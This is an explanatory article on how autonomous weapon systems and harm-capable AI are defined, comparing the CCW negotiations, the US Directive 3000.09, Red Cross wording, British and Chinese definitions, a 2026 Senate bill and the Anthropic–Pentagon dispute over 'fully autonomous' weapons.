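# Definitions of autonomous weapons and of AI systems capable of harm

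## What the definitions are for

The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A landmine arguably fits that definition, and so do the guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than ten years about what the category should include.

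Harm-capable AI is a wider category than autonomous weapons. It covers AI systems able to cause serious harm, whether or not anyone built them to do so. No single definition of it is generally accepted, but people who work on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, have proposed several related definitions. Some define harm itself, while others define an incident, an event in which harm occurred, and distinguish it from a hazard, which could lead to harm. Others list dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and a 2023 proposal tries to define "killer AI". Arms-control negotiators start with the weapon and argue about how much of its work a human still does, whereas AI-safety writers more often start with the harm and work back to the system.

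The arms-control debate takes place mainly under one treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework agreement with five protocols, each covering a type of weapon or its remnants, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The treaty belongs to international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. That law already applies to every weapon, and it forbids attacks that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. CCW states call the weapons they are discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). They gave the subject its first mandate in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and since 2017 they have worked through a Group of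 Governmental Experts (GGE). In September 2026 the group's chair told delegates that it had agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic UN transcript. In November the treaty's 128 parties agreed to continue talks aimed at new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

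### Different rules, different boundaries

A definition that suits one purpose can fail at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a commission fixing a border may aim for precision, a supreme court for fairness and a chemist for accuracy, so the standards for judging their definitions also differ. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) give the example of a yellow Labrador, which one can define by its place in the animal kingdom plus a few genes for coat colour, or as a dog that people traditionally use to retrieve game birds. Both definitions are fine in the right setting. Lundgren and Wood consider defining weapons closer to engineering than to science, because they see these definitions as tools that need to be good enough for some aim.

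Take a ban. States have to give up whatever falls inside it, so the boundary has to be narrow enough for them to accept and clear enough for others to see when someone crosses it. The Geneva talks have dealt with this by drawing more than one line. A broad characterisation fixes what the whole text is about, and separate prohibitions pick out smaller sets within it. Several delegations stressed in September 2025 that a system can fall under the characterisation without being illegal, as Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reported for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) follows the same plan. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the broad characterisation as the foundation for every later provision, then proposes a ban on a narrower class: LAWS "designed or used" so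 that the presence of a person triggers them, or whose target profile represents a person. (A target profile is the description, set by people, that a weapon matches against what its sensors detect.)

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens its characterisation of LAWS with a qualification, in square brackets, that it applies within the scope of the CCW and "for the purpose of these elements of an instrument". The characterisation may therefore not suit other uses.

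A weapons review can use a looser definition of autonomy. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty covers every new weapon, calling one autonomous affects only what the lawyers look for, such as whether anyone can predict what it will attack. Treating a borderline weapon as autonomous takes some staff time, but failing to do so could put an unlawful weapon into the field.

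A liability rule applies after an injury, when a court has to decide who pays. Its definitions therefore need to cover the event and the chain of causes behind it, and whether the software counts as AI, or as a weapon, may hardly matter. Strict liability, under which an owner pays even if nobody was careless, is an exception, because people need to know beforehand which things carry it. An incident register also covers events, but its keepers don't have to decide who was at fault. They need entries that different people would classify the same way, or the yearly counts mean little. They may also want to include near misses, because the same problem could hurt someone next time.

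A limit on AI development is probably the hardest of these boundaries to draw. It has to apply before the system has done anything, and perhaps before it exists, so there is no event to examine and often no stated purpose beyond being useful. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, suggests that policy makers define the scope of their rules by the source of the risk instead of using the term "AI". That source might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on its surroundings.

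### Too broad and too narrow

The extension of a definition is the set of things it covers. The extension of "prime number below ten" is 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a list that leaves out 2 is provably wrong. Definitions of weapons and AI systems can't be checked this way, because engineers keep making new ones and nothing in nature determines whether a mine belongs in the same category as a drone.

One can check whether a definition covers the right cases for its purpose. According to Schuett, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A single definition can be both. If AI means whatever is able to achieve goals in the world, the definition includes a program that plays games but excludes a self-driving vehicle that can't reliably identify pedestrians, because the vehicle fails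 at its goals. Yet the vehicle is the one a regulator should worry about. Lundgren and Wood find a similar flaw in definitions of weapons that "can" select and engage targets. Read strictly, these definitions exclude a malfunctioning weapon until someone repairs it.

The European Commission's 2021 first draft of its AI law made the opposite error. It defined an AI system by a list of programming techniques and by outputs such as predictions, recommendations or "content". *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, objected that this covered almost all existing and future software, including software that has nothing to do with AI. The final law has different wording.

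A definition isn't faulty just because it covers many systems, though. Lundgren and Wood think a broad definition of autonomous weapons may be useful for discussing basic questions of control and oversight. It seems right to include landmines in that discussion, since nobody decides at the time that a mine should explode. Including them in the definition for a new CCW protocol might achieve little, because an existing protocol already restricts mines.

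States also have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined. A government that already fields a weapon, for example, has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes it. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) reported in *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* that different views on how to define autonomy took up most of the GGE's first meeting, in November 2017. It explained that the definitions reflected states' technological capabilities and strategic interests as well as their ethical positions.

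Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a "right" definition of robots or AI exists, and advise lawmakers to regulate behaviour wherever possible, "verbs, not nouns". Where a law must have a definition, they want regulators to write it and to keep it short-term. Humanitarian law already regulates behaviour to a large extent. For example, it forbids attacking civilians, whatever the weapon. The advice helps less with a limit on AI development, because a law that regulates the verb "train" must still define what is being trained.

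### Built to harm, able to harm, has harmed

Definitions link a system to harm in at least three ways. Some cover systems built to harm, some those able to harm regardless of their makers' intent, and some those that have already harmed someone.

Arms control definitions have relied heavily on a weapon's purpose. UNODA summarises three of the CCW's protocols as dealing with weapons designed to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect, weapons primarily designed to start fires or cause burns, and laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. This wording excludes ordinary objects such as a surgeon's laser, which could blind someone but was not designed to. But designers can describe their purpose as they like, and a general-purpose system may have no particular purpose. Purpose is also easily confused with effect. UNODA's own list of treaty obligations describes the same fragments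 rule as covering weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure in that way.

A definition based on ability covers things that nobody meant as weapons, which makes it attractive for AI. But it also covers almost everything else, since even cars and kitchen knives can kill, so it needs thresholds for how severe the harm must be, under what conditions, and with how much human help. It also needs to distinguish capability, what a system can do under suitable conditions, from propensity, what it tends to do. A chemistry model might be very good at proposing poisons but never propose one unless a user asks.

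Past harm gives the firmest evidence, but it comes too late for prevention. Claims of past harm also depend on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Saying that a recommendation feed harmed a teenager roughly means that the teenager would have been better off without it, an outcome nobody observed.

The three often don't coincide. A mine that lies in a field for thirty years without going off has harmed nobody, though its makers built it to do harm. Lundgren and Wood describe a harder case, in which an insurgent disables a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and rams the gates of a military base with the car. They would say that the insurgent is using the car as an autonomous weapon system, but not that the car is one, partly because rules for weapons might otherwise extend into civilian life. They grant that there may be good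 arguments on both sides. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" wouldn't settle the question, since it applies only to things that already count as LAWS.

The long dispute in Geneva over the word "lethal" is partly about the same distinction. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and others want to drop the word. One reason Varella records is that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon.

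### Six criteria for a base definition

Lundgren and Wood want a base definition that people can refine for particular purposes, and they set six criteria for it. It should be as accurate as possible, broadly useful, acceptable to scientists and non-scientists, non-prejudicial, neutral on whether the thing it defines exists yet, and neutral on how that thing is used.

A definition can be useful without being accurate. Engineers rely on Newton's definitions every day, even though those definitions are wrong by the standards of modern physics. When accuracy and usefulness conflict, Lundgren and Wood lean towards usefulness.

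They call a definition non-prejudicial if it doesn't decide later arguments in advance. Suppose a weapon counted as autonomous only if it kept learning in the field. Testers could hardly vouch for a weapon that might change its own program, so it would fail the legal review that Article 36 requires. The definition would therefore make autonomous weapons illegal before anyone had debated their legality.

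Neutrality about existence rules out definitions that someone has written to make sure the thing does not exist yet, or that they do not own one. Lundgren and Wood's example is a former definition from the British Ministry of Defence, strict enough that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none. Neutrality about use means that the base definition covers weapons aimed at people and at equipment, lethal and less lethal, for defence and for attack. (A weapon already has a use, of course, so this can only be neutrality among the uses of weapons.)

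These neutrality criteria suit a debate better than a treaty, because people who negotiate a prohibition are trying to end an argument. Lundgren and Wood concede that the right definition may sometimes have to influence what follows. They also don't list ease of checking as a criterion. Schuett does, in a separate list that requires legal definitions to be precise, so that people can determine clearly whether a case falls under them, and practicable, so that this takes little effort and only the information people typically have. Both requirements could count as part of being "useful", but they matter a great deal to anyone who has to enforce a rule, since two drones may look identical and differ only in their software.

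### Eight test cases

Some of the cases that strain these definitions are weapons and some are not.

- A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle sets off its trigger, and UNODA counts it among weapons with autonomous functions.
- The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire on missiles approaching a ship, while the crew supervises.
- A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits around an area until an operator or its own sensors locate a target.
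- A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets for human officers and does not itself apply force.
- A self-driving car exists to carry passengers and can kill a pedestrian by mistake.
- A drug-discovery model, software for finding new medicines, proposed toxic molecules once researchers changed what it was searching for.
- A recommendation feed chooses posts or videos for each user, and any harm may build up slowly across millions of people.
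- A general-purpose AI agent carries out long tasks with software tools, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

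## Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention

The best-known version of this definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Participants in the international debate have used that wording widely, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human". Its glossary defines an operator as a person, which limits the significance of the change, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out.

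In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy in a memorandum meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due in early September. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

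### Three categories in Directive 3000.09

The directive sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does and not by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains to members of Congress. The 2023 edition has three categories:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that meets the definition above.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system meets it too, but its designers have given operators a way to step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
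- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. They aren't a halfway house between autonomous and semi-autonomous, although people often describe them that way.

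Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition had a similar exemption for supervised defensive weapons that did not select humans as targets. The 2023 edition extends the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

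The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite a number of news reports that it does. The policy requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term.

### The Red Cross and critical functions

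Modern weapons automate many functions that raise little concern, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions in 2014 to separate these from the tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns. It first listed four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it merged them into two. To "select" a target meant to search for or detect, identify and track it, and to "attack" meant to intercept, use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy it. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that could do both without human intervention.

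The ICRC's 2026 paper on selected issues in humanitarian law, as Sari quotes it, similarly describes weapon systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

Lundgren and Wood call this definition the standard view and attribute it to the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a ban and the US government has opposed one, so their agreement on the wording is some evidence that the definition doesn't settle the policy argument in advance. But parties that agree on the wording can still disagree about what each word means.

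### Activation and selection

Because the definition says "once activated", only human input after activation counts as *further* intervention. Writing the software, choosing the area and loading a target profile beforehand don't count, however much they determine in advance. The directive's glossary doesn't define activation. The time between activation and attack might be seconds for a missile, hours for a circling drone and decades for a mine. The directive addresses time in a separate design rule, which requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input. A weapon that broke this rule would still meet the definition of autonomous, though the department shouldn't approve it.

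Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, observes that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on target selection, but that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. Autonomous weapons are usually assumed to look only for matches to a target profile that people have supplied, rather than to invent their own kinds of target.

Suppose an operator sends an armed drone to find enemy vehicles in a valley. Before launch, people choose the type of vehicle, the features the drone should use to recognise it and the search area. The drone's sensors then detect a tractor, a lorry and two vehicles that match the profile, and the drone attacks one of the matching vehicles.

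If selecting a target includes the operator's choice of a vehicle type, then the operator and the drone selected the target together, and selection is not fully automated even here. If selecting means only finding and identifying a particular vehicle of that type, the drone did all of it. Sari objects that, on this reading, the definition ignores the human contribution that made the search possible.

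One could argue that this drone falls outside the category because a human chose the vehicle type, so it doesn't select targets without human intervention. That argument fails under the American wording, which considers only intervention after activation, because the operator made the choice before then. The argument is harder to rule out under the ICRC's 2015 formula, which has neither "once activated" nor "further".

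The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a model of tank does not qualify. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator orders an attack on the six tanks at a crossroads, but autonomous if the order covers any tank of that model within ten kilometres, because the operator has not selected the targets. This is probably the most useful distinction in the directive, though it leaves some hard cases, such as when the six tanks split up overnight or four others join them. Just Security questions whether the current classifications are fine-grained enough for different kinds of target group.

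Sari would rather treat selection as a series of steps than as a single act. NATO doctrine describes a long process in which each stage removes some candidates. The alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that planners may consider, analysts identify and research candidates, and reviewers check that each is a lawful military objective. Commanders then rank the approved targets, and the people carrying out the attack confirm that they have found the right one. A machine could in principle take over any of these tasks, but a weapon in the field usually performs only a few near the end.

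The Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, is the best-known candidate for a weapon that does more. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and described it as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drones researched, checked or legally validated their own targets.

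Sari therefore recommends reading "select" broadly, to cover identification and all these successive choices, and asking separately which of them people made before activation and which they left to the machine. This seems more accurate than either reading of the drone example. But it also makes the definition less of a yes-or-no test, which may be a drawback for an official who has to decide whether a weapon needs three signatures.

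The definition of selection also affects who must verify that a target is lawful. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapons reviews, also obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari argues, from the treaty's wording, military manuals and court judgments, that this duty concerns the particular person or object the weapon will hit. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, the object a sensor has detected may be a lorry. In Pavle Strugar's trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept as a defence the bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

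When a weapon searches for a type of target, nobody can finish verifying the target at launch, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will attack. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch, and holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right about the duty to verify and the ICRC is right about delegation, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully use such a weapon, except perhaps where only a lawful target could match the profile. Sari instead divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target under the law and identifying the individual object, and argues that people and machines can share these tasks.

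### Engagement and intervention

Engaging a target means attacking it. States have disagreed much less about this word than about "select", and Sari found that no participant in the Geneva talks had proposed a different meaning. Engaging targets also distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems.

The Pentagon directive covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", and the 2012 edition mentioned some forms of electronic attack as an example. A weapon that jams enemy radar by itself could therefore count. But the directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't apply to a program that breaks into the same radar's computer, even if the program chooses its own targets. This exclusion limits the policy's scope and doesn't show that such a program lacks autonomy.

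The directive counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it needs no further input to attack, so a supervisor's ability to press a stop button does not count as intervention. A supervised weapon will fire unless somebody stops it, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have chosen the target.

Human Rights Watch drew a similar distinction in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, based on the human's place in the control loop. A robot with a human *in* the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A robot with a human *on* the loop does both under the oversight of someone who can override it. A robot with the human *out* of the loop does both without any human input or interaction.

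Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapon" for both out-of-the-loop weapons and those with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively unsupervised. For example, a gun crew with two seconds to cancel a shot might not be able to make real use of a stop button. The directive requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This requirement addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't specify how much time an operator needs or how much damage is unacceptable.

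The loop terms are often matched to the directive's categories, sometimes incorrectly. A Congressional Research Service primer equates semi-autonomous with in the loop, supervised with on the loop, and the directive's main definition with out of the loop, or "full autonomy". It contrasts supervised weapons with the main definition, although the directive explicitly includes them in it. It also presents that definition as one of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a term that the directive's glossary does not include. As a result, the primer reports that the United States is not known to have any lethal autonomous weapon systems, even though the US Navy has since 1980 had supervised guns that meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

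### A mine, a gun, a missile and a drone

The Phalanx, one of those guns, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. According to Sari, during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Under the directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it is exempt from senior review because it defends crewed ships against incoming missiles.

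Britain took a different view in 2018, arguing that the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has specified but cannot both detect and select one based on its own reasoning. If selecting a target requires a weapon to arrive at its own criteria by reasoning, the definition clearly excludes the Phalanx. It also excludes nearly every other weapon, since the usual assumption is that people supply the target profile. Britain's reading therefore makes the definition depend on how intelligent a machine is rather than on what it does.

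A CCW protocol describes a landmine as a munition designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". Once armed, a mine attacks without further human intervention, so the only open question is whether it selects its targets. Sari thinks that mines typically don't, because they react to a stimulus without applying criteria or comparing alternatives. Lundgren and Wood include mines among the decades-old weapons that the standard view covers. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ over what counts as selecting. An anti-vehicle mine that ignores the weight of a person does apply a crude sort of criterion. The Pentagon avoided the question by stating that its directive does not apply to mines.

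A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its operator after launch. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only once they are in the air, so the missile's seeker makes the final match. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only targets selected by an operator are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on.

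That condition concerns how people use the missile. The hardware could be identical either way, so an inspector could not tell from the missile alone whether it was semi-autonomous or autonomous. The missile is semi-autonomous when the crew fires it at a known ship on an empty stretch of sea. If they let it search a wide area for any ship of a certain class, it begins to select targets autonomously, as Sari notes.

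The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, is a much clearer case of autonomous selection. Its operators launch it into a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions and compares them with a library of known hostile signatures. When it finds a match, it attacks without human confirmation. Sari regards this as genuine target selection. Under the directive's glossary, a library of signatures describes types of target rather than a specific group, so the Harpy would count as autonomous.

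Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile homes in on radar signals. In the use Sari describes, the crew fires a HARM at a radar they have already identified, so the homing makes the strike more accurate but does not select the target. Lundgren and Wood nevertheless list anti-radiation missiles, the class that includes the HARM, among the weapons that count as autonomous on the standard view. They may have broader uses of such missiles in mind. The difference between a HARM and a Harpy depends on whether somebody at launch knew which radar it would hit, not on what the weapon does when it finds one.

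### Is the definition too broad?

Lundgren and Wood think that defining autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention is too broad. Their examples include combat dogs and bats, which American researchers looked into fitting with incendiary devices and releasing over Japan during the Second World War. A "weapon system" built around such animals would fit the definition because they can pick out and attack targets without further instructions. Even human soldiers might fit, if one thinks of them as systems within a larger military system. But nobody proposes to regulate soldiers in this way, and adding a word such as "machine" would fix the problem, so this drafting flaw is not much of a reason to abandon the definition.

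Their chatbot example is closer to current technology. An information-warfare unit could set up chatbots to find foreign civilians online and post messages tailored to each of them. The chatbots would select and engage people with no further input, but only in the everyday sense of "engage". The ICRC takes engaging to mean using force, neutralising, damaging or destroying. Sari also shows that many armed forces understand a weapon as something designed or intended to kill, injure or damage. A chatbot that posts persuasive messages fits neither definition. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The objection works only if propaganda counts as a weapon, as some writers on modern conflict think it does.

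Lundgren and Wood object that the word "can" excludes broken weapons. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a faulty weapon may be more dangerous than a working one. The directive has rules on failures, but they apply only to weapons that its definitions already cover. A court or a weapons reviewer would probably read "can" as "can when working properly", but it would be better if the definition included those words.

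The most serious objection is that the definition puts a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea in the same category as a drone that finds and attacks people in a town. These weapons raise very different questions about civilians, supervision and reliability, so knowing that a weapon is autonomous is little help in judging how dangerous or lawful it is.

Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition still suits basic norms. A rule that somebody must be responsible for every attack, for example, ought to apply to the gun as well as the drone. They object only to using the standard view as the sole definition, because it is too broad for that. The Pentagon already uses it much as they would like, starting with a broad category and then separating the gun from the drone by asking whether the weapon is defensive, whether anyone supervises it and whether it targets equipment.

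### A Senate bill with an "or" in it

Three days after Trump ordered the update to the directive, Senator Adam Schiff introduced bill S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would turn much of the directive into law and copies many of its terms, including the rule that a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. But it also makes some significant changes that look minor.

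The bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage" targets with no further intervention from a human operator and no communication with one. Because the bill uses "or" where the directive has "select *and* engage", a weapon needs to perform only one of these functions to qualify. A fire-and-forget missile engages its target without further intervention, so it would count as autonomous even if the operator chose the target. It would also remain semi-autonomous, because the bill uses the directive's definition of that category, and so would fall into two categories that are supposed to be alternatives.

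The overlap matters because the bill, like the directive, exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, but only if they cannot function as autonomous ones. Hardly any guided weapon could meet that condition if it is read literally. The drafters may not have meant this, since the next subparagraph of the bill goes back to "select and engage".

The "and" in "select and engage" also has a weakness. Sari reports a concern that a system would fall outside the definition if a person rubber-stamped each target it proposed, because the machine would no longer be selecting. Sari would keep "select and engage" but read "select" broadly enough that a token approval does not count as human selection.

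The bill also differs from the directive in testing what a weapon can do. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous by doctrine and policy alone. A declared intention can keep such a weapon out of senior review under the directive, but could not under the bill. The bill's wording seems safer here, because an intention can change overnight without any change to the weapon.

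The bill also uses "select" in both of the senses that Sari distinguishes. Under its definitions, an operator who names a type of tank has not selected a specific target group. But its rule for uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators implies that an operator can select a type, because it forbids these weapons to attack "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. A drone cut off from its operator could apparently still attack a type of tank that the operator had chosen earlier, if it met the bill's other requirements. The 2012 directive had a similar rule, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons and mentioned only individual targets and specific target groups. The 2023 edition has no such rule.

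Supervised defensive guns would remain exempt from review unless their engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The requirements also apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. An old Phalanx might therefore count as an autonomous weapon but not be subject to them if its software isn't AI.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A Senate panel approved separate rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, but it was uncertain whether Congress would pass them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

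### What Anthropic and the Pentagon meant by "fully autonomous"

The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous", yet the phrase was central to a dispute in early 2026 between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had instructed the department on January 9 to adopt a new policy on the terms of use AI vendors must accept for their models. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

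In a public statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He thought they might be critical for national defence in the future, but considered current AI models too unreliable to power them. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same week that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

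These two similar-sounding positions cover different weapons. Amodei's description combines the standard definition with the out-of-the-loop condition. A supervised gun is autonomous under the directive because it automates both selection and engagement, but it probably falls outside Anthropic's exception because a human is still on the loop. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 usage, it would fall within the exception if the supervision were only nominal.

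Parnell's phrase covers even fewer weapons, because hardly any weapon operates without human involvement. Somebody builds it, gives it a target profile and sends it out. The directive's requirement of human judgement can be met in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service, it means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, and does not require manual control. An operator who launches a Harpy into a chosen area has been involved in all of these decisions. If Claude ran a drone of that kind, with nobody supervising it after launch, Anthropic's exception would apply, but the department could still truthfully say that it did not want weapons without human involvement.

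## Narrower definitions, and definitions built from parts

Britain, China and France have all used definitions under which almost no weapon counts as autonomous. The Pentagon and the Red Cross require only that a machine select and attack targets by itself, but these three governments added requirements such as understanding, learning, or complete independence from human command. Lundgren and Wood call such definitions the "demanding view". A definition this narrow left a government free to keep and develop nearly any weapon it wanted, whatever it said about autonomous weapons.

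### Britain and "higher-level intent"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a manual for commanders and their staff, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still supervise it. An automated system follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. The ministry classed the Phalanx as automated. It also warned staff officers that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British military would call it automated.

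This definition excludes many weapons. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks the first one it finds isn't autonomous under it, because the drone has no grasp of the commander's aim. If it recognises tanks with a neural network (software that learns from examples), it isn't clearly automated either, because nobody can work out its behaviour from a list of rules. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that such weapons fall between the two categories or get classed as automatic, and that the ethical and legal problems they pose then go unaddressed.

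The ministry said openly that the terms mattered for British policy on autonomous weapons and for its reading of international law. The policy was that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Article 36, a campaign group that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, objected that such a promise could sound progressive without constraining anything. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found that Britain was "out of step" with its allies, whose definitions focused on human intervention instead.

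Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems were very unlikely ever to gain the understanding that the definition requires. That forecast looks less reliable now that general-purpose AI agents carry out long tasks from brief instructions. Some systems might soon meet the definition, though none did before, but this would be hard to determine because the definition includes no test for understanding.

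In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced the manual with *UK Air Power*, which uses NATO's definitions. Under these, an autonomous system decides and acts to reach goals within set parameters, by an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". This definition is less demanding than the old one, yet the ministry repeated that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. It now described fully autonomous weapons as having no human involvement. In the same passage it attributed unpredictability to "a fully automated system", just after defining automated systems as predictable, so it seems to have had trouble distinguishing "automated" from "autonomous".

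Other British usage varied. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, recorded a definition from the government's defence laboratory that tied autonomy to the use of AI. In Geneva that year, UNODA listed Britain as a sponsor of a paper that characterised autonomous weapons by their functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target.

In December 2023 another Lords committee urged the UK government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, with lethal force added. The government refused. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers explained that people in this debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which they called a threat to British defence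 interests. They also objected that the committee's wording was about what a system could do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls never let it act autonomously.

This was candid, but two months later Lord Clement-Jones pointed out, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), that the lack of a definition allows Britain to claim it neither has nor plans fully autonomous systems. That claim is hard to disprove when "fully autonomous" has no fixed meaning.

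### China's five characteristics

In 2016 China, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, had called the definition of LAWS a precondition for discussing anything else about them. Two years later it proposed five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the device once it has started.
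- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China introduced the list with the words "not be limited to", so a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics and perhaps more. An old landmine arguably has the first four, but it doesn't learn. A Harpy attacks only radars that match its library, so it isn't indiscriminate. Armies seem unlikely to want a weapon with all five. A ban on such weapons would also add little, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

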